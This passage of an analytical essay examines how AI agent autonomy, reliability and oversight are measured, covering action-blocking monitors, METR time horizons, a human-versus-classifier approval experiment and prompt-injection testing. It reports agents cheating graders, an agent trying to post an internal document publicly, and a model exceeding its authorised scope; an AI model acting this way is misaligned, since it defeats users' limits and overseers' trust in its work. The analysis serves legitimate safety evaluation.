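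Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who distrusted Claude Code may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Claude also stopped on its own initiative, and asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it can recognise some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

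The study also compared autonomy with risk. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 on both, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A company that based its safeguards on autonomy alone would monitor the routine checks more closely than the handling of chemicals.

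About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person when there was none. But a customer may have reviewed the work later, outside Anthropic's records. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but the sample can't show how serious those were, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Anthropic studied only its own models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can check an agent's work by running it.

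### Grading Claude's share of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction, while at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

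Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work. That figure must include the 26%, since the two would otherwise exceed 100%. If the combined share is 90%, AL3 accounts for 64%.

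Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic noted in its September 2026 post that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The boundary between "large parts" under close direction and "most" under supervision is a matter of judgement. If the raters treated a quarter of the AL3 work as AL4, the headline figure would rise from 26% to 42%. Such a bias matters less for the trend if the raters apply the same standard every month.

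METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report and cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated survey answers about such matters. Work records avoid some of that difficulty but still need interpretation. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The index is useful for that question because it tracks AL3 and AL4, before AL5 is reached.

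The supervision that AL4 requires could be close or very light. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Staff presumably also supervised the agents they had started, but neither the index nor the number of blocked actions measures how carefully they did so.

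Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. They could rate a sample of the same work records themselves and publish how often they agreed with Claude.

### What a time horizon hides

METR tries to measure proficiency directly. It gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

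A manager who knows only the first figure might give the model an afternoon's work, and it would fail about half the time. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve against the logarithm of task length, the two figures imply a horizon of only about 7 minutes for 90% success. The 50% figure may be suitable for a job that people can easily check, but even 90% may be too low for a job where a hidden error would do serious damage.

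METR's time horizon measures the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a person. The agent might finish them in much less time, so a time horizon should not be confused with how long it can work unattended. Anthropic warned against comparing the two in its February study, where the longest one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later described METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR's tests involve no interaction with people and no real consequences, so they do not show how well a person and an agent would do the same job together.

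An agent's measured time horizon also depends on how the evaluator scores cheating, for example when the agent satisfies the program that marks the test without doing the task. The horizon is longer if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (June 2026) reported 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

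The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest, although they describe the same model. Choosing between them means deciding whether a user could depend on work produced by cheating, so METR couldn't measure the model's proficiency without also judging its trustworthiness. A buyer would learn more from the strictest figure together with the share of runs in which the model cheated.

### An experiment on over-reliance

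The best numbers on over-reliance come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each action instead and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

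A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once during each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands. The published totals imply the following results.

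| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers accepted 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, an over-reliance rate of 86%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% regardless of session length.

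The table also shows that a second check by a person would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, up from 89.0% with the classifier alone. As with the two Patriot batteries, the person and the classifier could make the same mistake.

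The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, or they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline during long sessions may also be partly because the people who get through 50 requests are those who click fastest.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked. Without those figures, readers can't calculate the under-reliance rate or tell how well the testers or the classifier distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones.

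Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of approval requests, most of which are probably for safe commands. If the testers refused safe commands at the same rate, then after 50 requests they were refusing 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, which is barely better than refusing at random. This comparison is only suggestive because the testers and the users are different groups.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically. Users can see from a plan what the agent intends to do, while a single command often gives them little basis for judging it.

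Frequent permission requests also led to disuse. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the disuse followed from abuse, because the designers made the user's job a long series of approvals without enough regard for how people would cope.

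Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for all use.

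In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which protects against harm even if both the user and the classifier make a mistake.

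### Claude Code's proficiency, trustworthiness and flexibility

Claude Code users can switch between manual approval, auto mode and no checks while keeping the same model and tools. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice, although users make part of that choice. The Air Force's three requirements cover more of what a company would want to know before choosing a setting.

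The evidence of proficiency is strongest for software. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, so an independent test would be more convincing. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the results apply to those fields.

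Trustworthiness depends on whether users can tell when to rely on the agent, and they learn little about rare dangers from their own experience. In a later analysis, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent takes 100 actions an hour and one in 100,000 is dangerous, a typical user would see one dangerous action in about 50 weeks.

Auto mode reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for users to notice such an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user then has to judge a series of doubtful actions after a long period without judging any, like the driver of a level 3 car who has to take over. Users might consider these requests more carefully because they are rare, but the experiment didn't test this.

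The classifier must also handle prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Since repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent tests, each attack can be counted once, and zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Attackers could also invent methods unlike any of those tested.

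Claude Code is quite flexible. It can move between coding and research, work under close direction or alone, and look for another method when the first one fails. Zacharias and colleagues treat that last ability as a strength, but it can also cause harm. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't share an internal document in the intended way. A more rigid program would have reported an error and stopped, but Claude tried to put the document somewhere public, and a classifier blocked the attempt.

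Under the Air Force's working definition, people tell a machine what not to do as well as what to do. But a user who asks an agent to share a document is unlikely to list every place the document mustn't go. An agent that can find more methods has to infer more of these limits.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The apparent reason is that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent exceeds its scope if, for example, its user asks it to examine one computer system and it also examines another that seems relevant.

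The report is second-hand and doesn't establish how often this happened or how serious it was. If it is accurate, OpenAI held the model back because it was not trustworthy enough, however proficient it was. The four-dimension profile doesn't measure trustworthiness, and greater autonomy or goal complexity could make the problem worse.

Choosing a lower level of autonomy would only partly help. At level 4, the user approves important actions, but the agent usually has to recognise which actions are important. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem of level 4. An agent that misjudges its authority may not ask for approval, so the user would have no chance to refuse. Testers would need to count how often an agent acts outside its instructions, including on tasks it completes successfully.
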